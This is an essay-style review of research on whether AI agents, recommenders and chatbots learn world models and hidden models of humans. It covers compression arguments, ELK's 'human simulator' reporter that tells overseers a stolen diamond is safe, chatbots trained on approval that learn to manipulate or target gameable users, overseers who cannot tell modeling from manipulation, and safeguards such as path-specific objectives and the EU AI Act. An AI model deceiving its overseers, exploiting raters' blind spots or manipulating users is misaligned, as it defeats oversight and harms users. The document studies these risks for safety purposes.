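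### Randomness, hidden states and outside changes

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could decide every bet by coin toss and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, at 0.11 instead of 0.07 for the same 0.3 probability, failure rate of 0.1 and 50 tries.

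Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets can work for agents that don't randomize. Suppose an optimal agent can aim either for the user to return after the next notification, which has a probability of 0.3, or for the user to ignore the next three, which has a probability of $0.7^3\approx0.34$. It chooses the second goal. If that goal instead requires the user to ignore four notifications, its probability falls to 0.24 and the agent chooses the single return. These two choices imply that the probability of a return is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

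The extension to hidden states is less helpful for recommenders than it sounds. Its goals still refer to the real states, which the agent can't see, so an agent may reach a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. A recommender has this kind of goal, because it is rewarded for clicks, which it observes, and not for making anyone less bored or lonely.

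According to Richens and colleagues, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related theorem that an agent must have learned a *causal* model if it adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Adapting to such changes requires more than adapting to new goals. Suppose a video site's users tend to be lonely when they watch late at night. To pursue new goals under familiar conditions, the site only has to predict that loneliness and late viewing go together. If a phone company then starts blocking videos after midnight, the site must also have learned whether late viewing makes people lonely or loneliness keeps them up. Success under many such changes would be better evidence that a recommender models humans than success at new goals alone.

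### A person in place of the environment

People fail most of the assumptions in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

| The theorem assumes that | With a person and a typical recommender |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states | Nobody can list a person's states of mind, though a site can keep a finite record |
| Every state can be reached from every other | Some users quit for good, and nobody can watch a film for the first time twice |
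| The probabilities stay the same | People learn, age and get used to notifications |
| The agent sees the whole state | The site sees clicks but not boredom |
| The agent has at least two actions | This holds |
| The agent can pursue many goals | The recommender has one objective and does not take goals as inputs |
| The agent comes within a known distance of the best possible result | Nobody knows the best possible result |

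The second and third rows undermine the extraction method as well as the guarantee. The bets require the same person to return repeatedly to the same state of mind, unaffected by earlier tries.

One could instead treat the whole stream of visitors as the environment and the site's finite records as its states. When one visitor quits, another arrives with an empty record, so earlier states recur. A large population also changes more slowly than a person. The theorem might then roughly apply to a system competent at many goals, but the recovered model would predict how records change, which is not the same as predicting how people change. Its probabilities would only be averages over everyone with the same record, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's two students, who click on the same articles for different reasons, would share one set.

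The lack of varied goals is harder to overcome. An advertising system would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions if each client could choose which response the system should produce over many contacts with the same customers. A chatbot would also come closer, because it accepts almost any goal stated in words. A company could tell it to calm a customer down, keep him talking or persuade him to renew a contract. But the theorem requires reliable success over long sequences of sub-goals, and the customer's state would still be hidden and changing.

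A system that fails the conditions may still have a model, because the theorem proves only that they are sufficient. The Sokoban agent had one objective and could make irreversible moves, yet its weights contained much of a dynamics model. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether recommenders model humans.

### Recoverable from the choices or used inside the agent

Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only what an outsider can work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they prove the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". In the notification example, the agent could be a table with a row for each bet. Its rows would read "more than 2" and "at most 3", and none would contain the number 0.3. The inspector gets that number by finding where the answers change and dividing by ten.

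This resembles a probe that computes the answer itself, but the inspector uses no labeled examples, applies the same procedure to every agent and has no other source for the 0.3. The information must therefore be in the policy, although this doesn't show that the agent calculates with it.

The table also becomes less plausible as the number of goals grows. The theorem is about agents that are competent at every goal up to a given depth, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A table could hold the few bets that the proof uses, but an agent of realistic size would have to work out its answers to all these goals from something more compact. This is an argument from simplicity and is not part of the theorem.

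Published criticism of the older theorem raises a similar issue. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates as it senses things. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues treat this interpretation as a stance the observer takes, so an observer with a different idea of the agent's purpose might attribute different beliefs to it. The beliefs may also be trivial, which is how they account for robots that manage without any apparent model.

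Their criticism has less force against Richens and colleagues' theorem. Two people who agree on what the states are will recover nearly the same probabilities from a competent agent, and they can check these against the real environment. The recovered model is therefore not trivial, but the theorem still can't show that the agent uses it.

Two papers come closer to showing what an agent must store. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems give the agent a label for its task or environment, and recover the model by varying that label. The agent it studies gets no label and sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the environment has to be in its memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent that does well on average without seeing the full state needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs. These results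 fit recommenders better than the earlier ones do, since nobody tells a site what kind of person has just logged in. They also bear on whether an agent uses what it stores, because an agent that can't act well without a memory must be consulting it. But what an agent must remember still depends on its tasks, so it doesn't need to remember who is lonely if none of its tasks depend on loneliness.

To find out whether an agent uses a probability that an inspector has recovered, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and colleagues warn that intervening on its internal state risks circular reasoning, because expecting a sensible response already assumes that the agent has a causal model. Researchers can avoid this by treating the sensible response as a prediction that may fail. Suppose they found an activation in the notification agent that seemed to store the 0.3 and changed it to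 represent 0.6. If the agent calculates with this value, it should now switch sides at 6 returns out of 10 instead of 3, and its answers to bets on 20 or 50 notifications should shift to match. If it instead looks up its answers in a table, changing one row would change only one answer.

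## The argument that compression favors simulating humans

A giant table of answers is an implausible explanation of a competent agent because something more compact would do the same job. The same appeal to simplicity supports a bolder argument about people. It holds that training on enough human responses will produce a human simulator, the highest of the four grades, because simulating people is the shortest way to describe what they do:

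1. Training favors short descriptions that fit the data.
2. People's responses all come from the same kind of brain, and a few settings per person account for most of the differences between them.
3. One general simulator, plus those settings, can therefore describe everyone's responses.
4. The simulator takes many bits to describe, but only once, whereas a description without it needs extra bits for every person.
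5. With enough people and situations, the simulator is part of the shortest description, so training will tend to find it.

None of the theorems about world models goes this far, because none shows that anything inside an agent reasons as a person does.

### Counting the bits

Researchers call the preference for short descriptions the principle of *minimum description length*. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both know which situations people faced, and Alice wants to tell Bob how the people responded. She first sends a model, then whatever else Bob needs to recover the exact responses. The total cost in bits is

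$$L=-\log_2\alpha(h)-\log_2 p(Y\mid X;h)$$

where $X$ stands for the situations, $Y$ for the responses and $h$ for the model. The first term is the cost of the model, which is low if the code that Alice and Bob agreed on gives that model a high probability $\alpha(h)$. The second is the cost of the responses. A response that the model considered 50 percent likely costs 1 bit, and one that it considered 25 percent likely costs 2.

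Suppose each person makes 200 yes-or-no choices. Alice could send them as a plain table, use a factor model such as matrix factorization, or use a simulator.

| Description | Bits for a person's settings | Bits per choice | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of choices | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Factor model | 20 | 0.75 | 170 |
| Simulator | 20 | 0.5 | 120 |

In this example, the factor model typically gives the actual choice a probability of 59 percent, and the simulator gives it 71 percent. The simulator saves $b=50$ bits per person, but its shared part takes $E$ more bits to describe than the factor model's. With $N$ people, it gives the shorter description when

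$$bN>E$$

If $E$ is $10^9$ bits, the simulator compresses better once there are more than $10^9/50$ people, or 20 million, and large platforms have more users than that.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how short a human simulator could be. If it took $10^{12}$ extra bits, it would break even at 20 billion people, more than are alive. The simulator saves 80 bits per person compared with the plain table, but almost any model that uses a regularity in the data would beat the table. The factor model is the more meaningful comparison because it already uses much of what people have in common.

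Centaur, the network trained on psychology experiments, offers a rough check. Its advantage over psychologists' formulas is about 30 bits per person, or less than 2 million bits for all 60,092 participants. Its training added roughly 100 million numbers, which would take up far more space even at one bit each. A better code might shorten them, but by this count the formulas still give the shorter description.

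### The human simulator in alignment theory

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the term "human simulator" for a possible failure in training an AI to answer questions. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

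Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

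Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty on length may still favor the human simulator, even though it has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, because the translator may be even longer. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, the translator has to specify which arrangements of them count as a diamond. Its length can keep growing as the predictor gets more complex, while the simulator's length depends only on the human model. Like the calculation above, this argument compares a fixed quantity with a growing one, but here the growth comes from the predictor rather than the number of people. Their claim is also more modest, because they look for cases in which a training method *could* fail and don't have to show that failure is likely.

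Mistakes in the training answers strengthen this argument. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, a simulator that copies their mistakes scores better than an honest translator. A system trained on approval always has this incentive to copy mistakes, because correct answers earn no extra approval when its users are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the scene, whereas the translator may be able to reuse the predictor's computation. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough that simulating a person takes little time, but they consider it more promising than a penalty on length.

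If a human simulator does form, researchers might be able to recognize it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out that it should contain a description of the human's model and perform much the same computation as a human. Researchers could therefore train another model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations. That second model would be a kind of probe, so it would face the usual problem that a probe may compute its predictions itself rather than find them already computed in the activations.

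In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considers keeping an AI from learning about people, so that it has no human model to reuse when it answers questions. But he thinks some information will inevitably leak, since the objects people make reveal how they think, and the training answers may be enough to infer how people see the world. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes a similar point about designing a city's transit system, which is hard to do without information about the riders. Christiano is also wary of any safeguard that depends on keeping facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, and prefers methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people.

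Some writers go further and argue that a strong predictor of people would contain agent-like parts with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this more likely, though only slightly. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that a system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. One of these arguments is that an imitator might learn to pursue goals with inhuman thoroughness, because "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a shorter instruction than "achieve it as a human would". They answer that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one in which they act like people throughout.

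Another argument is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which may discover that controlling people would help it achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation requires only the somewhat lazy planning that people do, and that nothing in the imitator would carry out the simulated plans. Neither reply gives a reason to doubt that the imitator simulates humans. When Cohen and Hutter discuss deception, they assume that a good imitator has a part that computes how a human would act.

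### Whether training finds short descriptions

Ordinary training minimizes errors, usually with a penalty on large numbers in the network, and neither is the same as minimizing description length. A small number can still take a lot of information to specify. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes longer to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 instead of 1/10), as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*.

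Researchers started with networks that already solved a task perfectly and tested whether further optimization would preserve the solution. One network, which takes 113 bits to describe, predicts strings of correctly matched parentheses. They evolved it by random mutation and selection under different objectives. With a penalty on squared weights, the kind used in matrix factorization, it grew to 1,140 bits and its predictions on test strings became 10.7 percent worse than the optimum. With the same penalty but only the weights allowed to change, it grew to 408 bits and became 1.2 percent worse. With description length as the objective, it stayed at 113 bits in both settings. Ordinary gradient descent also moved networks away from perfect solutions on the three tasks where they tried it. Their measure of description length has no gradient, so they could not use gradient descent to minimize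 it.

Shaw and colleagues avoided that problem with a measure of description length that gradient descent can reduce. They tested it on transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots. The task was to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A solution they built by hand takes 870 bits to describe and works on strings outside the training range. Training from random weights on the same objective produced a network that takes 2.8 million bits to describe. It classified every training string correctly, but only 60 percent of strings outside the training range. Training may therefore fail to find a short description even when the objective rewards one.

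Other experiments suggest that training behaves as if it weighed fit against complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares two strategies a transformer can use to infer its task from a sequence. A memorizing strategy matches the sequence to tasks seen in training, while a generalizing strategy applies a rule that also covers new tasks. Memorizing almost always fits the training data better, but it becomes more complex as the variety of tasks grows. The networks generalized when that variety was above a certain level, but below it they could generalize at first and then switch to memorizing later in training. Widening part of the network also favored memorizing, as if the penalty on complexity were weaker in larger networks.

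If each task is a person, this threshold is the nearest experimental counterpart to the 20 million. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in theory and simulation. Errors on new tasks rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100. Tasks with more dimensions required a greater variety of training tasks, which suggests the threshold for something as complicated as a person could be very high.

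But in these experiments, the alternative to a simulator is closer to a lookup table than to a factor model. That matters because a model can generalize without learning how its data was produced. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Some networks generalized to new processes by tracking how often each state occurs, while others tracked how often one state follows another, which captures how the process works. A recommender could likewise generalize to new people with a better factor model, without simulating them.

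### The cost of simulation and the poverty of clicks

A short description may also be slow to use. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit in a few lines. They switch each square of a grid on or off depending on its neighbors, yet they produce patterns that travel across the grid and interact. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that an observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules. An observer with limited power does better to learn the types of pattern and how each behaves. The best model under a computing limit can therefore contain more information than the process that generated the data.

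A fast model of people might be a long collection of habits, tastes and types instead of a compact simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from sociological principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Speed matters a lot for a recommender that scores thousands of videos whenever someone opens a page. Matrix factorization with vectors of 50 numbers needs 50 multiplications per video, and simulating the viewer's reasoning would presumably need vastly more. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it replies has more computation available for simulating people.

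The responses may also contain too little information to justify a simulator. Suppose a user clicks on 5 percent of what a site recommends. Given only that rate, each response takes an average of 0.29 bits to record, so 200 responses take about 57 bits. To save 50 bits more than a factor model does, a simulator would have to predict almost every click. If it saves only 1 bit more per person, the break-even point rises from 20 million people to a billion. Written messages carry much more information than clicks, but a chatbot trained on approval may get only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a whole conversation.

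Many different thoughts can also lead to the same click. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows how this kind of information loss affects learning. Networks learned to apply pairs of operations to binary numbers, with some pairs left out of training. They were right 88 to 94 percent of the time on the pairs they had seen. Accuracy was 73.2 percent on one unseen pair of logical operations, but only 28.2 percent on an unseen pair that began by discarding the last digit, so that different inputs gave the same result. Even on the hardest pair, the networks beat methods that only interpolate, the best of which seems to have reached 7.2 percent. The networks had therefore learned something general, but the training data also fit a shortcut that failed on the unseen pair.

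The argument has a further gap for systems trained on reward. Description length depends on the probability a model gives to every response, whereas a policy only has to pick the best action. Suppose people click on one video 30 percent of the time and on another 20 percent. A policy that acts as if the first figure were 90 percent still picks the right video and gets the same reward. But encoding people's responses to that video takes 2.4 bits per showing on average with the wrong figure, compared with 0.9 with the right one. Training that adjusts only the choice of video does not correct the error. The compression argument therefore applies best to systems that learn to predict people, such as a reward model or a language model in its initial training on text, and worst to a policy that learns only which actions earn reward.

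### General mechanisms or collections of heuristics

Recent studies of prediction in simpler worlds disagree about how often networks find the general rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits and tested what it had learned by having it extrapolate from a small amount of new data. The network predicted orbits accurately, but the force law recovered from its answers was nonsensical. It behaved as if it relied on task-specific heuristics rather than Newton's mechanics, which would have been far shorter to write down.

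Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a more favorable conclusion about TaxiGPT, a network trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Other researchers had taken its navigation errors as evidence that it had no coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues intervened on its activations and found that it represents intersections and streets, tracks its position and uses a kind of compass that points to its goal. They attribute the errors to interference between intersections whose representations overlap. Judging the two networks only by their behavior would have meant overrating the orbit network and underrating TaxiGPT.

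*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tests the preference for short descriptions more directly. In its artificial world of 1,024 states, doing action A and then action B always has the same effect as doing action C. This rule is much shorter than a list of cases, and a network that had learned it could predict the tenth of the C cases that the researchers withheld from training. Networks trained to predict the next state got every familiar case right and none of the withheld ones. Networks trained on data with the same regularity, but with an objective that rewarded learning how actions combine, got 92 percent of the withheld cases right. That fell to 50 percent when the training data also left out the two-step routes to the same states.

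None of these networks learned from people, and the evidence from networks that did is even weaker. No study described here finds a human simulator in a recommender trained from scratch on human responses. The Sokoban agent learned a general rule from reward alone, but it was a rule about boxes rather than people.

The calculation changes for a chatbot that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing. If that training produced something like a simulator, training on feedback would not have to build another, and $E$ would shrink to the bits needed to connect the existing one to the new task. If the simulator saved 50 bits per person, it would offset a connection of 10,000 bits after 200 people. Christiano worries about this reuse, and it is the most plausible way for a system trained on people's reactions to end up simulating them, though the simulator itself would have come from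 the text.

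## Whether hidden models of humans are more dangerous than explicit ones

If feedback training reuses a model of people that a chatbot learned from text, engineers may not be able to find that model, check its predictions or switch it off. That sounds worse than a separate predictor, which they can at least test. But someone who wants to exploit people would probably find the separate predictor more useful. Researchers have mostly debated the more basic question of whether advanced AI should contain models of people at all, and their reasons are relevant to this comparison.

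### The case for doing without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant first worry that when an AI models people, people are less able to check its work. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its makers test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting evidence. A plan that looks good is probably good if the AI knows only about transit. But if the AI also knows what reviewers find convincing, the plan may only suit the reviewers, so their approval is no longer an independent audit.

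Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans, half of them good, and reviewers approve all the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might catch 45 of the 50 flawed plans, so 91 percent of the plans they approve would be good. An AI that knows what the reviewers overlook might get 40 of the flawed plans approved, and then only 56 percent of approved plans would be good.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't fully solve the problem. When reviewers reject a plan, engineers change the system and try again, which over many rounds favors systems whose flaws reviewers miss. They consider this pressure weaker than optimization inside the system, which happens more often. That difference is less reassuring for a system trained on approval, because each thumbs-up acts as a small review and training adjusts the system to get more of them. Its outputs can come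 to exploit whatever raters overlook, even if it never forms a model of the raters.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second worry is that a programming mistake seems more dangerous in a system that knows what people want. If engineers accidentally reverse the sign of an objective based on human preferences, the AI works toward what people least want, whereas the same mistake in an objective about solving puzzles makes it fail at puzzles. They also consider modeling people very close to manipulating them, because an AI that can predict people's mistakes can exploit those mistakes. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

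These dangers require models of humans at different levels of detail. Statistics on which phrases reviewers like could be enough for a system to get a flawed plan approved. The reversed sign is dangerous only if the system represents what people want, and the worry about suffering applies mainly to systems that simulate humans.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it, and nobody has a good way to specify complex, useful tasks without drawing on what people want. They recommend deciding early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all.

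### Whether overseers could tell modeling from manipulation

Garrabrant's main reason had changed by February 2021, when he discussed the question with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He still thought that a system that models people might start manipulating them, but he was more concerned about whether overseers could detect the manipulation. He thought that after perhaps twenty years of work they might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had no hope that they could distinguish an AI that modeled people legitimately from one trying to manipulate them. A ban on all modeling of people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

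A recommender shows why the second distinction is hard to make. If it predicts that a viewer is about to get bored, it can use the same prediction to suggest something better or to send a notification at midnight to draw him back.

Shah agreed that overseeing a system is harder when its task is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its feedback comes from people. An AI that people train to do physics doesn't need to learn much about them, but one that works in sales or marketing does. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen experiment offers some support for this argument, because probes recovered more about partners from agents whose task let them assign subtasks.

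Shah conceded during the conversation that feedback contains more information about people when they judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Using numbers he admitted were invented, he guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1 percent in a sales system.

Giving up such feedback creates its own safety risk. An AI that doesn't learn how to reason from people has to learn through something like evolution, and overseers may find the result too alien to understand. Shah also expected the protection to fail in a vastly more capable AI. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, learn about the outside world to get them, and soon know enough about people to deceive them. Garrabrant didn't want to rely forever on AI without human models. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk,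 wasn't sure which was safer, and wanted research on both. Shah doubted that AI without human models would be useful enough and preferred to work on oversight, though he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Recommenders, advertising systems and most chatbots have tasks much closer to sales than to physics. If Shah is right, a capable one will learn a lot about its users however engineers train it. Engineers can test whether a credit-scoring network's last layer reveals race, then train the network to hide it. Garrabrant mentioned a possible check based on a much better version of this method, which could detect thinking about people. Such a check seems far off, since engineers have had trouble removing even gender from recommenders' vectors. For these systems, the practical choice is therefore between a hidden model and an explicit one.

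### Hidden and explicit models compared

| | Explicit model | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Engineers know where it is and can ask it for predictions | Researchers have to search for it and may miss it |
| Removal | Engineers can delete it, but not what other components learned from it | Deleting it may damage other functions or leave traces |
| Accuracy | Training corrects its wrong predictions | Training may correct only errors that lower the reward |
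| Reuse | Another planner, or a thief, can apply it to a new goal | It may be of little use for any other goal |
| Detecting manipulation | Overseers can forecast how users would change with and without the system | Overseers mostly have to judge from behavior |

An explicit model of humans is often a neural network, and engineers may not understand how it reaches its predictions, but they can compare those predictions with what people do. An explicit model can also contain a hidden one. For example, a reward model that engineers built to predict approval may also estimate the rater's age, even though they didn't design it to.

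Deleting an explicit model may also come too late to disable an adversary trained with it. Dezfouli and colleagues' signal-task adversary worked without the learner model that had helped to train it. Their investment task showed how easily people can reuse such a model for a new goal. Chatbots are an exception to the table's entry on reuse, because anyone can ask one to apply what it has learned about people to a new goal.

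A hidden model can help a company avoid responsibility, as the betting app that sends free bets shows. If the app uses the planner, a regulator who demands its records will find a prediction that certain users are 40 percent likely to quit and a calculation that stopping them is profitable. If the company instead trains a neural network on profit, and the network sends the same free bets to the same people, the company can truthfully say that it never built a model of gamblers or decided to target people who were about to stop. Nobody will know which part of the network to remove. Standard tests may also miss the problem, as they did in Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

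The best argument that explicit models are more dangerous is that they let a planner practice without involving real people, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries did. A betting company could test millions of schemes on simulated gamblers without receiving a complaint, then use only the most effective ones on customers. A policy that learns directly from customers has to make its mistakes on them, which is slower and leaves a record. Anyone who stole a copy of the explicit model could also practice on it.

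An explicit model of humans can help protect them. Carroll and colleagues used one to forecast and penalize changes in users' preferences. If a hidden model and an explicit one were equally accurate, the hidden one would be worse for anyone trying to prevent harm, because overseers can at least query the explicit one. In practice, an explicit model will often be more accurate and apply to more situations, which makes it more dangerous if its owner wants to exploit people. The owner's aims and the quality of oversight therefore probably matter more than whether the model is hidden or explicit.

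To test this directly, researchers would train two systems on the same users for the same reward, one with a separate predictor of people and one without. Overseers would then look for manipulation in both. The researchers would have to match the systems for engagement, or one might do more harm only because it was more capable. Comparing Dezfouli's adversaries, which trained against an explicit model, with Williams's chatbot, which had none, can't replace this test because their tasks, users and rewards all differ.

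### Removing the incentive to influence people

Some safeguards don't require anyone to find the hidden model. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system so that it has no incentive to change people, whatever model of them it has learned. They call part of the environment *delicate* if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs might be an example.

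A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over users' tastes if controlling them would help it earn reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea with a question: if the system could choose its influence on users' tastes separately from its other effects, would that choice matter? The incentive requires a causal path from the system's actions through users' tastes to its reward. A path-specific objective excludes reward that comes through that path.

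Let $U$ be the total reward, $a$ an action and $Z_a$ the delicate state that would follow it, such as the user's tastes after a recommendation. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)]$. Path-specific training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would have followed a default action $\bar a$.

In the earlier two-turn example, a long-horizon recommender started with true crime because that raised the chance of a later true-crime click from 30 to 60 percent. If its objective instead treats the viewer's tastes as fixed, starting with true crime is worth at most $0.30+0.40=0.70$ expected clicks. Showing cookery twice is worth 0.80, so the recommender does that.

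A myopic recommender would also show cookery, but it would do no long-term planning. A path-specific recommender can still plan to build loyalty through good service, provided its designers don't treat loyalty as delicate. Myopic training is also hard to guarantee, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop showed. Williams and colleagues' chatbot still targeted gameable users despite myopic training.

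Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person as still on the path, gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the agent sometimes acts at random, it may push the person into the river by accident and then take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to prevent such accidents. Likewise, if a recommender accidentally gave someone a gambling habit, a path-specific objective would not give it a reason to undo the damage.

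They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had made readers' interests drift further. They changed the score that decides which recommenders the training copies. One version calculated the score as if readers' interests had never changed, another used the interests readers would have had with random recommendations, and a third assumed a simple rule for how interests develop. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and lengthened training by less than 15 percent. Context swapping, Krueger's remedy, reduced the drift at first but increased it later. Some drift remained with every method, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed readers' interests.

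The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. But they also describe a case where stability fails because the articles a user finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender could then radicalize users just by showing them those articles, even if it had no incentive to change them.

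Designers also have to estimate what users would have wanted if the system had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot measure the required effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, though a simulation can calculate them. With real users, designers would probably need something like Carroll and colleagues' preference model, which underestimated the harm in its own test. Designers might therefore have to build an explicit model of humans to protect people from a hidden one.

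### Judging a system by its effects

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation whether or not the system contains a model of humans. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

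The ban can apply even if no human intends the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they let it exploit reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned similarly, and it could plausibly fall under the ban if a company released it to people struggling with alcohol. The chatbot that said goodbye early to collect "Love" reactions probably would not, because it did no significant harm. A separate ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list gullibility, so a regulator might have to rely on the general ban to protect gullible users.

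The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on enforcement were due to apply only from August 2, 2026. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which predates enforcement, member states said they lacked practical experience with the bans. The Commission considered that the bans already covered the most harmful cases of addictive design and potentially the most harmful self-help chatbots, and it decided to keep monitoring both. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding.

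A test based on a system's effects still raises some questions about how the system works. Under the guidelines, manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. When no human intended the manipulation, regulators need another way to decide whether it was incidental. One possible way, based on Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of incentives, is to ask whether training favored manipulating users because doing so raised the system's score. If it did, the manipulation is hard to call incidental.

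Regulators also need evidence that people would otherwise have decided differently. A company can estimate the average effect by withholding the system from a random group of users and comparing the two groups. This requires no human model, but it can miss targeted harm. If a chatbot makes 2 percent of its users 10 percentage points more likely to drink heavily and doesn't affect anyone else, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 points. To detect the 10-point effect, investigators would have to identify the vulnerable users and examine them separately. The Act's recital on manipulation, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes harms that accumulate over time, which a short comparison could also miss.
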